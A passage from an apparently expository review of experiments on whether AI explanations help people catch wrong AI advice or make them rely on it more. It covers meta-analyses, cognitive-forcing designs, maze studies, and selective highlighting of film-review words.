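On the income task, accuracy averaged about 64% without AI, 70% with the AI's answer, and 73% with both the answer and an explanation. The gain from the answer was statistically significant, but the further gain from the explanation was not. On the reoffending task, none of the differences was significant. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the group who saw only the AI's answer, they might have credited explainable AI with an improvement that came mostly from the answer.

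They also found no sign of deference. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the difference. Adding the explanation did not significantly change how often they followed it. Each participant saw a different random sample of 50 cases, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular mistakes by the AI. But with 50 people per group, the study could have missed a modest rise in overreliance.

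### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can detect effects too small for one experiment to show. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). In many of these experiments the standard deviation is around 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 means accuracy rose by roughly one percentage point.

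Schemmer and colleagues started from 393 articles and found nine they could combine, which covered 44 experimental conditions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked a broader question, comparing human–AI teams with whichever partner did better alone. Mishra and colleagues cite this analysis, which covers 106 experiments.

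| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Evidence | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no advice | 33 comparisons | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained against unexplained advice | 11 comparisons, 999 people | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | 38 comparisons | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
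| Haag | Explained against unexplained advice | 68 comparisons, 7,706 people | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Team against the better of person and AI | 370 effects | −0.23 (interval below zero) |

The first two meta-analyses both found that AI advice with an explanation is much better than no advice, but that the explanation itself adds at most about a point of accuracy. Haag's larger sample made this small gain statistically significant. However, the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poorly reported random assignment. In studies with a low risk, it was only 0.05 and not significant.

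Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so two of the 11 comparisons behind their figure don't test the effect of giving reasons. They also couldn't include Bansal's experiment in this comparison, because all of its AI-assisted groups saw a confidence score, which left no group without an explanation. They estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which includes substantial harm and substantial benefit.

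One experiment in their sample, by Carton and colleagues, compared explanations of different lengths. People judged whether online comments were toxic. Their accuracy was 52.4% when the AI highlighted all the toxic content, 52.6% when it highlighted only the worst passage, 51.8% when it highlighted single words, and 52.5% without highlights. People hardly did better than guessing in any group, so the experiment is poor evidence that length doesn't matter in general.

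The average of −0.23 from Vaccaro and colleagues means that teams typically did worse than their better member alone. It doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because it compares teams with individual members rather than explained advice with unexplained advice. It also shows how unusual Bansal's result was, since every team in that study did better than either partner alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Vaccaro and Malone work, human-AI combinations were more promising on tasks that people did better than the AI.

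These averages all measure accuracy, so an effect near zero may mean that explanations changed nothing, as seems to have happened in Alufaisan's experiment. It may also mean that explanations made people more accurate when the advice was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out, as they roughly did in Bansal's beer review task.

### Trust and shifted responsibility

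In June 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues published *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an experiment on why explanations might increase agreement with both right and wrong advice. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half of them also saw a SHAP explanation, which the researchers limited to a few features to avoid overloading people. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time.

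The researchers counted harmful switches, in which someone dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, in which someone did the reverse. Participants averaged 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. After the twelve cars, they rated how clearly they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then used linked regressions to estimate how these ratings related to the switches.

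People who had seen explanations felt they understood the AI better. Among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views of its responsibility, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But they also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. These two indirect routes had a combined coefficient of 0.43, so feeling that one understood the AI was associated with more harmful switches overall (0.17). The net association with helpful switches was also 0.17, though none of the separate routes to helpful switches was significant.

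The experiment doesn't show that the explanations themselves caused more harmful switching. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, which had a modest effect on how well people felt they understood the AI (0.19). Multiplying this by the 0.17 link between felt understanding and harmful switches gives an indirect effect of only about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after making their decisions, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it. The experiment supports trust and shifted responsibility as plausible causes of overreliance, but doesn't establish how much an explanation adds to either.

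### Where overreliance rose and where it did not

Researchers often summarise this period by saying that explanations increase overreliance. The experiments support that for some tasks and displays only.

| Experiment | Effect of explanations when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews and LSAT | More wrong decisions than with confidence alone |
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | Overreliance higher with the fullest display, along with agreement with correct advice |
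| Alufaisan and colleagues, income and reoffending | No significant change in how often people followed the AI |
| Matschak and colleagues, car values | No clear overall difference in harmful switches |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | Fewer wrong decisions than with confidence alone |

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, but they saved time and often made decisions more accurate. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues had people choose insulin doses. People who saw explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who didn't, but their decisions were not significantly better.

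Studies therefore more often find that explanations fail to reduce overreliance than that they clearly increase it. When overreliance rises, people often also agree more with correct advice, so explanations may still be useful when the AI is very accurate, even though they don't help people find its mistakes.

People may also trust advice more because of information that has no bearing on whether it is right. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two verdicts agreed. Seeing that the verdicts conflicted hardly changed their decisions.

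The book reviews are the main exception in the table. Anyone who read the text could easily recognise the AI's mistakes. On the LSAT, checking an argument for an answer could take as much thought as working out the answer, and only 2% of LSAT participants reported using the explanations to check the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues based their reply to these results on that difference in effort.

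## 2021–2023: Why people accept explained advice without checking it

An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if they check it, and few of Bansal's participants did. Researchers have proposed that people either take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't read it closely, or could check it but decide that it isn't worth the effort. The difference matters for focused explanations because a short explanation may be easier to check but still make the AI look competent.

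### Explanations as a sign of competence

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave the first account in *To Trust or to Think*. They drew on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on rules of thumb from slow, deliberate thinking. They argued that people form a general impression of how good the AI is, and that the mere presence of explanations improves this impression. Designers of explanations usually assume that users will think slowly about each one.

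Some results on trust fit this account. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real information raised trust in a recommender system almost as much as genuine ones. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people rated a system as more reliable and competent when it gave explanations, and their trust did not differ significantly between explanations given as pictures, rules or text. Both results concern how people rated the systems, not how much they relied on them.

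*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. However, this was the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with what everyone had already answered. People took almost twice as long over their final decision when the AI disagreed with them, so they were not ignoring explanations altogether. They seem to have put more effort into the cases where they and the AI disagreed, which fits the second account better than the first.

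The same study also contains some of the clearest signs of deference. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations and initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, but the results suggest that the text persuaded newcomers without helping them tell good advice from bad.

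### Making people think first

If people fail to catch errors because they don't engage with explanations, making them engage should help. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgment when someone is making a decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited online. Each participant saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Both choices came from lists of about ten ingredients.

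A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with how much each would cut the carbohydrates and how well it matched the flavour. A participant could spot the error by noticing that the rice on the plate, say, was missing from the list.

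Two of the designs displayed the advice and explanation immediately, one of them adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three forced people to think first:

- On demand: participants saw the advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants made their own choice first and could then revise it.
- Wait: participants looked at the meal for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

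Each participant worked with two different designs, or with one design and no AI. The table shows how well they found the ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But people with no AI still did much better on these meals than people in any forcing design. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

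Forcing did not raise team accuracy either. Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw the explanation immediately and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that agreement with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%, so new errors on correct advice largely offset the errors people avoided on wrong advice. By the same rough calculation, discrimination rose from about 8 points to 19, so forcing seems to have improved people's judgment of the advice.

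Buçinca and colleagues reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, though the direct comparison only partly supports this. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and preference (3.62 against 3.78) could have arisen by chance. The main evidence is a correlation in which people did better when the AI's advice was wrong if they were using designs they trusted and liked less. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who notices the AI overlooking a heap of rice has good reason to trust it less.

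The researchers also split participants by their need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of entirely correct decisions from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. The share rose from 3% to 6% among the others, which was not a significant change. The two groups gained almost equally on finding the ingredient alone (21 and 17 points), so the larger benefit to people who enjoy thinking appeared mainly on the harder, two-part decision. Only the people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

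This experiment shows that people can catch more errors when something slows them down, but it can't show that explanations cause overreliance, because every design with AI advice included an explanation. Slowing people down may also work less well on longer text. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that a language model had written for tasks such as summarising product reviews. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. None of these groups differed significantly in overreliance from people who got no questions. Questions about assumptions led to less overreliance than what-if questions, although participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

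### When checking is worth the effort

The second account treats overreliance as a choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the mental effort of a task against what they gain by getting it right, as economists would expect. Their framework is verbal, but it can be written as an inequality. Let w be the chance, in the person's own estimate, that the advice is wrong. Let s be the chance that checking exposes an error and leads to the right answer, V the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and C the verification cost. If checking never spoils a right answer, it is worthwhile when

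w · s · V > C.

Suppose a loan officer thinks the AI's advice is wrong on 10% of files. She can check the nine rows of a feature-importance table against a file in five minutes, which she values at €5, and doing so would expose 60% of the errors. Avoiding a wrong decision is worth €100 to her. The expected gain from checking is 0.10 × 0.60 × €100 = €6, which is more than €5, so she checks. If she thought that only 5% of the advice was wrong, the gain would be €3 and she would accept the advice unchecked.

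The competence account fits into the same inequality. An explanation that makes the AI look competent lowers w, the officer's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and one that is easy to verify lowers C. A single explanation can do both, in which case the lower w makes her less likely to check the advice and the lower C makes her more likely to.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extended this reasoning to how long a person should check. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. Checking therefore saves time only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, an ideal worker spends less time checking a more accurate AI, but the share of finished tasks that still contain an error stays at about 0.85%. Making errors quicker to find lowers that share. Lijo tested parts of the model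 on an AI reviewer, so its results for people are still predictions.

### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes because they could vary the difficulty. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When an explanation showed the AI's path to a wrong exit, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

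The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted. Without explanations, overreliance was higher on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance. It reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50), where following a marked path is much quicker than searching for one. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy on hard mazes. The researchers had expected it to reduce overreliance on medium mazes too, but did not find a reduction.

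In the second study, 170 new participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The researchers compared them with the 170 people who had seen the path highlighted in the first study. Both groups got the same path, but written directions are slow to follow through a maze. People overrelied on the AI more with written directions than with highlights on both medium and hard mazes. Written directions made no difference to overreliance compared with the answer alone, at any difficulty. This counts against a simple version of the competence account, in which any explanation should have made people more trusting.

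In the third study, the researchers made errors on hard mazes even easier to see. In one version the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it continued past the wall in blue. Nobody who saw the blue path followed wrong advice. The exact rates are uncertain because only 15 people saw that version and 16 saw the cut-off path. The researchers also compared these people with participants from the earlier studies. Most real systems couldn't use this design, because an AI that could detect where its path crossed a wall could also detect that its answer was wrong and look for another exit.

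In the fourth study, 114 people earned a bonus for each hard maze they got right, 1 cent for half the session and 50 cents for the other half. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents. As in the first study, it was also lower with highlights than without. But people must have cared about being right as well as about the money. Their basic pay worked out at 20 cents a minute. Because the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time, checking its answers perfectly would earn on average only 0.2 cents more per maze at the smaller bonus, which is less than a second's pay. The first three studies paid no bonus, and highlights still reduced overreliance on hard mazes. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes.

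The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations by how many credits they would give up to get one. For each maze, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer with an explanation as well. The offer with the explanation started at 50 credits, rose each time a participant turned it down and fell each time they took it, so after five choices it approached the point where they had no preference. A highlighted path was worth about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more than written directions. On a medium maze, 19 credits came to roughly 2 cents. People therefore valued explanations more when they saved more work, as the effort account predicts, but the study didn't measure whether people checked the AI's answers.

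The studies together give good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and mistakes matter more. It is much less certain that this holds for other tasks. Before the maze studies, the researchers tested the same idea with questions about Wikipedia articles, with the relevant sentence highlighted. The effects appeared small, and they stopped early with far fewer participants than planned. They suspect that even their longer, five-paragraph texts were too easy to skim. In pilot tests of the mazes, details such as a progress bar or a name for the AI also changed the results.

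Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another explanation for cognitive forcing, which is that it makes relying on the AI take more time and effort. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for the advice saves little time by accepting it without thought, so they have little reason not to look at the plate themselves.

### Do long experiments make people careless?

Participants in these experiments make many similar decisions in one sitting, often 20 to 50. By the fortieth, they may be tired or bored and stop checking, even if they would have looked carefully at a single important case. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether this could explain the overreliance that earlier researchers had found.

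In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's answer with LIME highlights, and others saw only the answer. The researchers put one wrong answer in every block of five biographies to track overreliance over time. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

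Overreliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, and people spent less and less time on each biography. Participants who took the short sessions relied on wrong advice at least as much as the others, and some complained about having so many sessions. The rise might come from fatigue, or from trust that builds up as people use any AI without learning when it is wrong. With about a dozen people in each group, the study was too small to separate these explanations.

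The objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about the exact rates of overreliance. It matters less when comparing groups that did the same number of tasks, such as one shown highlights and one given written directions. How much it matters also depends on the setting. A loan officer with forty files to review works under much the same conditions as the participants, but a patient choosing between two treatments makes only one decision.

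### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalized the point about verification, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A marked path through a maze does this because following the path is much easier than finding it. A feature-importance explanation usually doesn't, because it shows which factors influenced the AI, and those can be sensible even when the answer is wrong.

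One of their comparisons uses highlights of similar format and length for two different tasks. If the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible.

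Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and all five teams of person and AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and only three teams did better than either alone. Those three had also done so when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. This close match supports Fok and Weld's claim, but it is not an independent test, because they themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published.

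Explanations also can't make every answer checkable. The loan officer can check whether debt payments really take up 46% of an applicant's income, but not whether the applicant will default next year. In a task like this, an explanation can help people spot a wrong input or a strange reason, but it can't confirm the answer. Fok and Weld point out that two identical applications may turn out differently, so following the same advice counts as correct in one case and as overreliance in the other. They would rather ask whether people rely on whoever is more likely to be right.

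Helena Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that few existing methods produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself. For chatbots, linking to sources may be one such method. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that give customers false information, concludes that sources make checking easier, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Even so, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some people who trusted chatbots highly accepted answers without checking them, although they had fact-checking tools at hand.

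### What the two accounts predict for short explanations

According to the effort account, a shorter explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. "Refused because of the applicant's overall profile" is quick to read but gives the loan officer nothing to verify. A longer explanation sometimes makes checking easier. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which people must say which of three exits is closest. They expect that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would help little, since people would still have to find the other two routes to compare. Showing the paths to all three exits would let people see which is closest.

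Giving fewer reasons can also hide errors, which lowers s in the inequality. Suppose the officer gets only the two most important factors instead of nine. Checking them takes one minute and costs her €1, but exposes only 25% of the errors instead of 60%. A right decision is still worth €100 to her.

| Share of advice she thinks is wrong | Nine factors (checking costs €5) | Two factors (checking costs €1) |
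|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gain €6.00: she checks | Gain €2.50: she checks |
| 5% | Gain €3.00: she accepts unchecked | Gain €1.25: she checks |
| 3% | Gain €1.80: she accepts unchecked | Gain €0.75: she accepts unchecked |

If she thinks 10% of the advice is wrong, she checks either explanation, but with the short one she misses errors that the long one would have exposed. At 5%, she checks only the short explanation, so it helps her. A small change in her beliefs or in the effort of checking can make her stop checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar sudden switches in a more detailed model of workers who hand tasks to an AI.

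On the competence account, even a short explanation can make people defer more. After reading two clear reasons, the officer might believe that the AI is wrong only 3% of the time when the true figure is 5%. She would then move from the middle row to the bottom one and stop checking, although the explanation is as easy to verify as before and the advice is no better.

Experiments can test whether a short explanation makes advice easier to check or mainly makes the AI look competent. Easier checking should help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, whereas an appearance of competence should make them defer to the AI. In the maze studies, the explanation that was easier to check reduced overreliance, but it showed the same path as the written directions, so the studies didn't isolate the effect of brevity. Testing that requires partial explanations that leave out some of the reasons.

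## 2023–2025: Two direct tests of showing less

Two papers compared a full explanation with one that left out or greyed out part of it, with opposite results. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) greyed out some of the words that an AI had highlighted in film reviews. In the main comparison, people followed the AI's mistakes less often than with the full explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) withheld parts of the explanation for a suggested solution. People followed the AI's mistakes more often than with the full explanation, though less often than with no explanation.

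### Choosing which words to keep

Lai and colleagues drew on Miller's point that people select their reasons to suit the listener when they explain something. To do the same, a designer needs to know what the listener wants, which depends on what the explanation is for. A loan officer wants the factors relevant to an applicant's risk. An engineer looking for faults in the software wants the odd factors that the model should not be using. A rejected applicant wants the factors she can change, such as how often she applies for credit. Lai and colleagues tested only selection by relevance.

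Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It was right on 85.2% of the test reviews, while the best models could reach almost 95%. LIME picked the ten words that had most influenced each answer. The display coloured words blue if they counted towards a positive answer and red if towards a negative one, with darker shades for stronger influence. A review that the AI called positive might have eight blue words and two red ones.

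The researchers shortened this explanation in three steps:

1. Participants read ten sample reviews and gave their opinion on which words mattered. One group typed in the words they considered important (open-ended input). Another group saw the AI's highlighted words and marked whether they agreed that each was important (critique).
2. The researchers used each participant's answers, about 100 labels, to train a small model that predicts whether the participant would find a given word relevant. The model represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. It can therefore generalise from "superb" to "excellent".
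3. In each new review, the display kept the colour on highlighted words that the small model predicted to be relevant, and turned the others grey.

The small model learned only which words people consider relevant. It had no information about whether a review was really positive or whether the AI had judged it correctly, so any help it gave in catching mistakes was a by-product. Lai and colleagues greyed words out rather than hiding them so that readers could still see everything LIME had picked out.

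### A first study without a gain

In the first study, 118 people recruited online judged the same 20 new reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. About 40 people gave open-ended input, about 40 gave critiques, and the rest gave no input and saw LIME's original highlights.

The greyed-out words did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06). If anything, the group that had given open-ended input did worst on both. One reason may be that these participants supplied too little material. They named 11 different words on average, while people who gave critiques approved 52. Nearly all of the ten words they named most often were praise, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing", and none was negative. With this one-sided data, the small model often greyed out "best" and "like".

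One review raved about the singing of Deanna Durbin, a film star of the 1930s, but the AI judged it negative. In an example from the open-ended group, words such as "this" and "to" stayed red and seemed to support the AI's mistake, while in an example from the critique group they were grey. People in the open-ended group made more mistakes on this review.

Participants made most of their mistakes on two of the 20 reviews. Greying out words reduced mistakes on those two but increased them on others. Lai and colleagues concluded that using a fixed set of reviews had been a poor choice, because the results depended heavily on a few texts.

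People who had given input rated the AI as more useful and said they understood it better, but their decisions were no more accurate. They also found the study more mentally demanding. It is unclear whether the grey words caused these differences, because these participants had also worked through ten extra reviews and had some influence over what the AI displayed.

### Fewer mistakes on randomly chosen reviews

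The second study removed both problems. Its 161 participants gave no input. The researchers took a majority vote among the people who had given critiques in the first study and trained one small model for everyone. Two groups of about 40 saw reviews drawn at random for each person, one group with the original highlights and the other with irrelevant words in grey. Two more groups saw the original fixed set of reviews, split between the same two displays.

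Each random draw again contained ten reviews on which the AI was right and ten on which it was wrong. Lai and colleagues report accuracy, overreliance and how often people agreed with the AI overall. Agreement with correct advice follows from these figures. When half of the advice is wrong, overall agreement R is the plain average of agreement with correct advice a and overreliance b, so

a = 2R − b.

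With the original highlights this gives 2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6%, and with grey words 2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1%. Putting these values into the accuracy formula gives exactly the team accuracy the researchers measured.

| Randomly chosen reviews | Original highlights | Irrelevant words in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement with correct advice (calculated) | 93.6% | 95.1% |
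| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Discrimination (calculated) | 49.2 points | 63.6 points |
| Team accuracy, AI right on half of the reviews | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Team accuracy if the AI were right 80% of the time | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| Team accuracy if the AI were right 95% of the time | 91.7% | 93.8% |

The differences in accuracy, overall agreement and overreliance were all statistically significant. Overall agreement with the AI fell because participants rejected more of its wrong advice. Of ten wrong answers from the AI, a typical participant followed 4.4 with the original highlights and 3.2 with the grey words. Agreement with correct advice rose by about one decision for every seven participants, which is too small to mean much.

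The signal detection measures support the same conclusion. Discrimination between good and bad advice (d′) rises from 1.66 to 2.14, while the general inclination to accept advice (c) changes little, from −0.69 to −0.59. Participants became more selective about which advice they accepted instead of deferring to the AI. Few experiments on explanations have found such a clear improvement in discrimination.

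The gain would be smaller with an AI that people might actually use, since fewer of its answers would be wrong. If it were right 80% of the time, team accuracy would rise by 3.8 points instead of 7.2, and both teams would be more accurate than the AI alone. The team with the original highlights would stay ahead until the AI was right about 90% of the time, and the team with grey words until about 93%. Above those levels, copying the AI's answers would be more accurate.

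These projections assume that people would accept and reject advice at the same rates with a more accurate AI, but they might not. People who read the reviews carefully can notice that an AI is wrong half the time, and may become suspicious of it. A more accurate AI's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

### How far to trust the result

On the fixed set, the grey words again did not significantly improve accuracy, which tended to be slightly lower with them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the unusual reviews in that set. The random draws are the better test in one respect, because they came from a pool of 500 reviews with about 74 AI mistakes, while the fixed set had only ten. But the fixed set was originally a random draw of 20 reviews from the same pool. If the benefit disappears in such a sample, it probably varies a good deal from text to text. Across the two studies, the researchers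 compared accuracy three times and found a significant gain once, with about 40 people in each group. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of that gain.

The grey words did better than the original highlights, but nobody knows whether they did better than no explanation, because neither study included people who worked alone or saw the AI's answer without highlights. People working alone got at least 85% of the reviews right in Bansal's pilot tests. If film reviews are about as easy, Lai's participants might have done better without the AI on a set where half of its advice was wrong.

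Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that explanations may not reduce overreliance when people judge reviews, because people can find the answer themselves with little effort. The 13-point fall in overreliance in Lai's experiment doesn't contradict them. The original highlights may have increased overreliance, as highlights did for beer reviews in Bansal's experiment, and the grey words may only have reversed part of that increase.

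The shorter display didn't save time either. People took almost exactly as long with grey words as without them (p = 0.76), presumably because they still had to read the review.

### Why grey words might expose a mistake

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the words that stayed highlighted after the selection. On reviews that the AI got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer rose from 35.9% before the selection to 43.5% after it. On reviews that the AI got right, the share hardly changed, from 77.7% to 79.2%.

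Suppose the AI calls a negative review positive. Its six blue words are "this", "and", "story", "her", "fun" and "beautiful", and its four red words are "is", "waste", "boring" and "worst". Most readers would say that "this", "and", "story", "her" and "is" don't express an opinion about a film. Turning those five grey leaves two blue words and three red ones, so most of the coloured words now support the correct answer.

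The irrelevant words in this example supported the wrong answer because they had helped to cause it. A model trained on only 200 reviews can easily pick up accidental links, such as a common word appearing more often in positive reviews. When such links decide the answer, it is likely to be wrong, and people who know which words express an opinion can filter out the irrelevant ones.

The effect was weaker in the experiment than in the example. When the AI was wrong, an average of only 43.5% of the coloured words favoured the right answer, so most still favoured the wrong one, though by a smaller margin than before. In the original display, 77.7% of the coloured words supported the AI's answer when it was right and 64.1% when it was wrong, a gap of about 14 points. With the irrelevant words in grey, the figures were 79.2% and 56.5%, a gap of about 23 points. A reader who only compared the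 amounts of blue and red would therefore have had a better clue to whether the advice was right.

This mechanism is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, and one of their results counts against it. The share of words supporting the true answer also rose on the AI's mistakes in the fixed set, but people's decisions there did not improve, so a better balance of colours is evidently not enough by itself. On some reviews, the text may matter much more to readers than the highlighting.

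The grey words may also have worked as a warning. Lai and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Chen and colleagues that a feature-importance explanation shows only how the model reached its answer, so people can detect a mistake only by comparing the explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done. When the word "this" is grey, people don't have to make that comparison, because the colour marks it as a word that influenced the AI but should not have. Hiding the irrelevant words completely would remove the benefit if it came from this warning, but would work just as well if it came from the cleaner balance of colours.

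An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding a group that sees only the relevant words and another that sees the same number of words greyed out at random. Random greying would leave the balance of colours roughly unchanged, so if it also reduced overreliance, the cause would be that a fainter display persuades people less.

### When relevance is the wrong rule

Selecting the words that people expect to matter can hide a model's worst faults. In the message classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host" revealed the fault. Leaving them out of the display would have made the classifier look sensible, and showing them in grey would have made them easier to overlook. To find such faults, Lai and colleagues recommend emphasising the reasons that people find strange instead.

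The same concern applies to how well people felt they understood the AI. In the second study, participants who saw the grey words said they understood its predictions better than those who saw the original highlights. But the display had toned down some of the words that drove the predictions, and nobody tested whether participants could say how the AI worked. They may have understood it better or just seen a version of its reasoning that was closer to their own.

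People's opinions about relevance are also imperfect data. Participants tended to reject words that pointed away from a review's overall sentiment, such as "bad" in a positive review that criticizes the acting. These words are real evidence for the other side, and a complete account of the review should include them. Lai and colleagues found the rejections too unreliable to use, so they trained the small model on the words that people had approved, with randomly chosen other words as examples of irrelevant ones.

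Even so, the words the small model most often greyed out in the critique group included "no", "not" and "bad" alongside "this" and "movie". "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The model judged each word without its context, so it couldn't distinguish a "not" that matters from one that doesn't, and the display greyed out some evidence along with the noise.

Film reviews suit this method because almost everyone knows which words express praise. Lai and colleagues doubt that it would work as well with input from people who know little about the task, and they suggest asking specialists. Tables of numbers are also difficult because a factor's importance can vary from case to case. For example, a short time in the current job might matter for an applicant with no savings but not for one with large savings.

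### Withholding part of a solution

De Jong and colleagues left out parts of the explanation for a different purpose. Ghosh and colleagues describe partial explanations as a kind of cognitive forcing, in which the designer withholds some of the AI's reasons so that people have to work out the rest themselves. On this view, withholding reasons serves the same purpose as a compulsory pause.

In the first of two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines with a length written on each. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short pieces of text. In both, an AI suggested a solution. Some participants saw no explanation, some a partial one and some a full one.

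People who saw partial explanations followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw none. Full explanations reduced overreliance further. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanations and performed better. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern on the harder part of their meal task.

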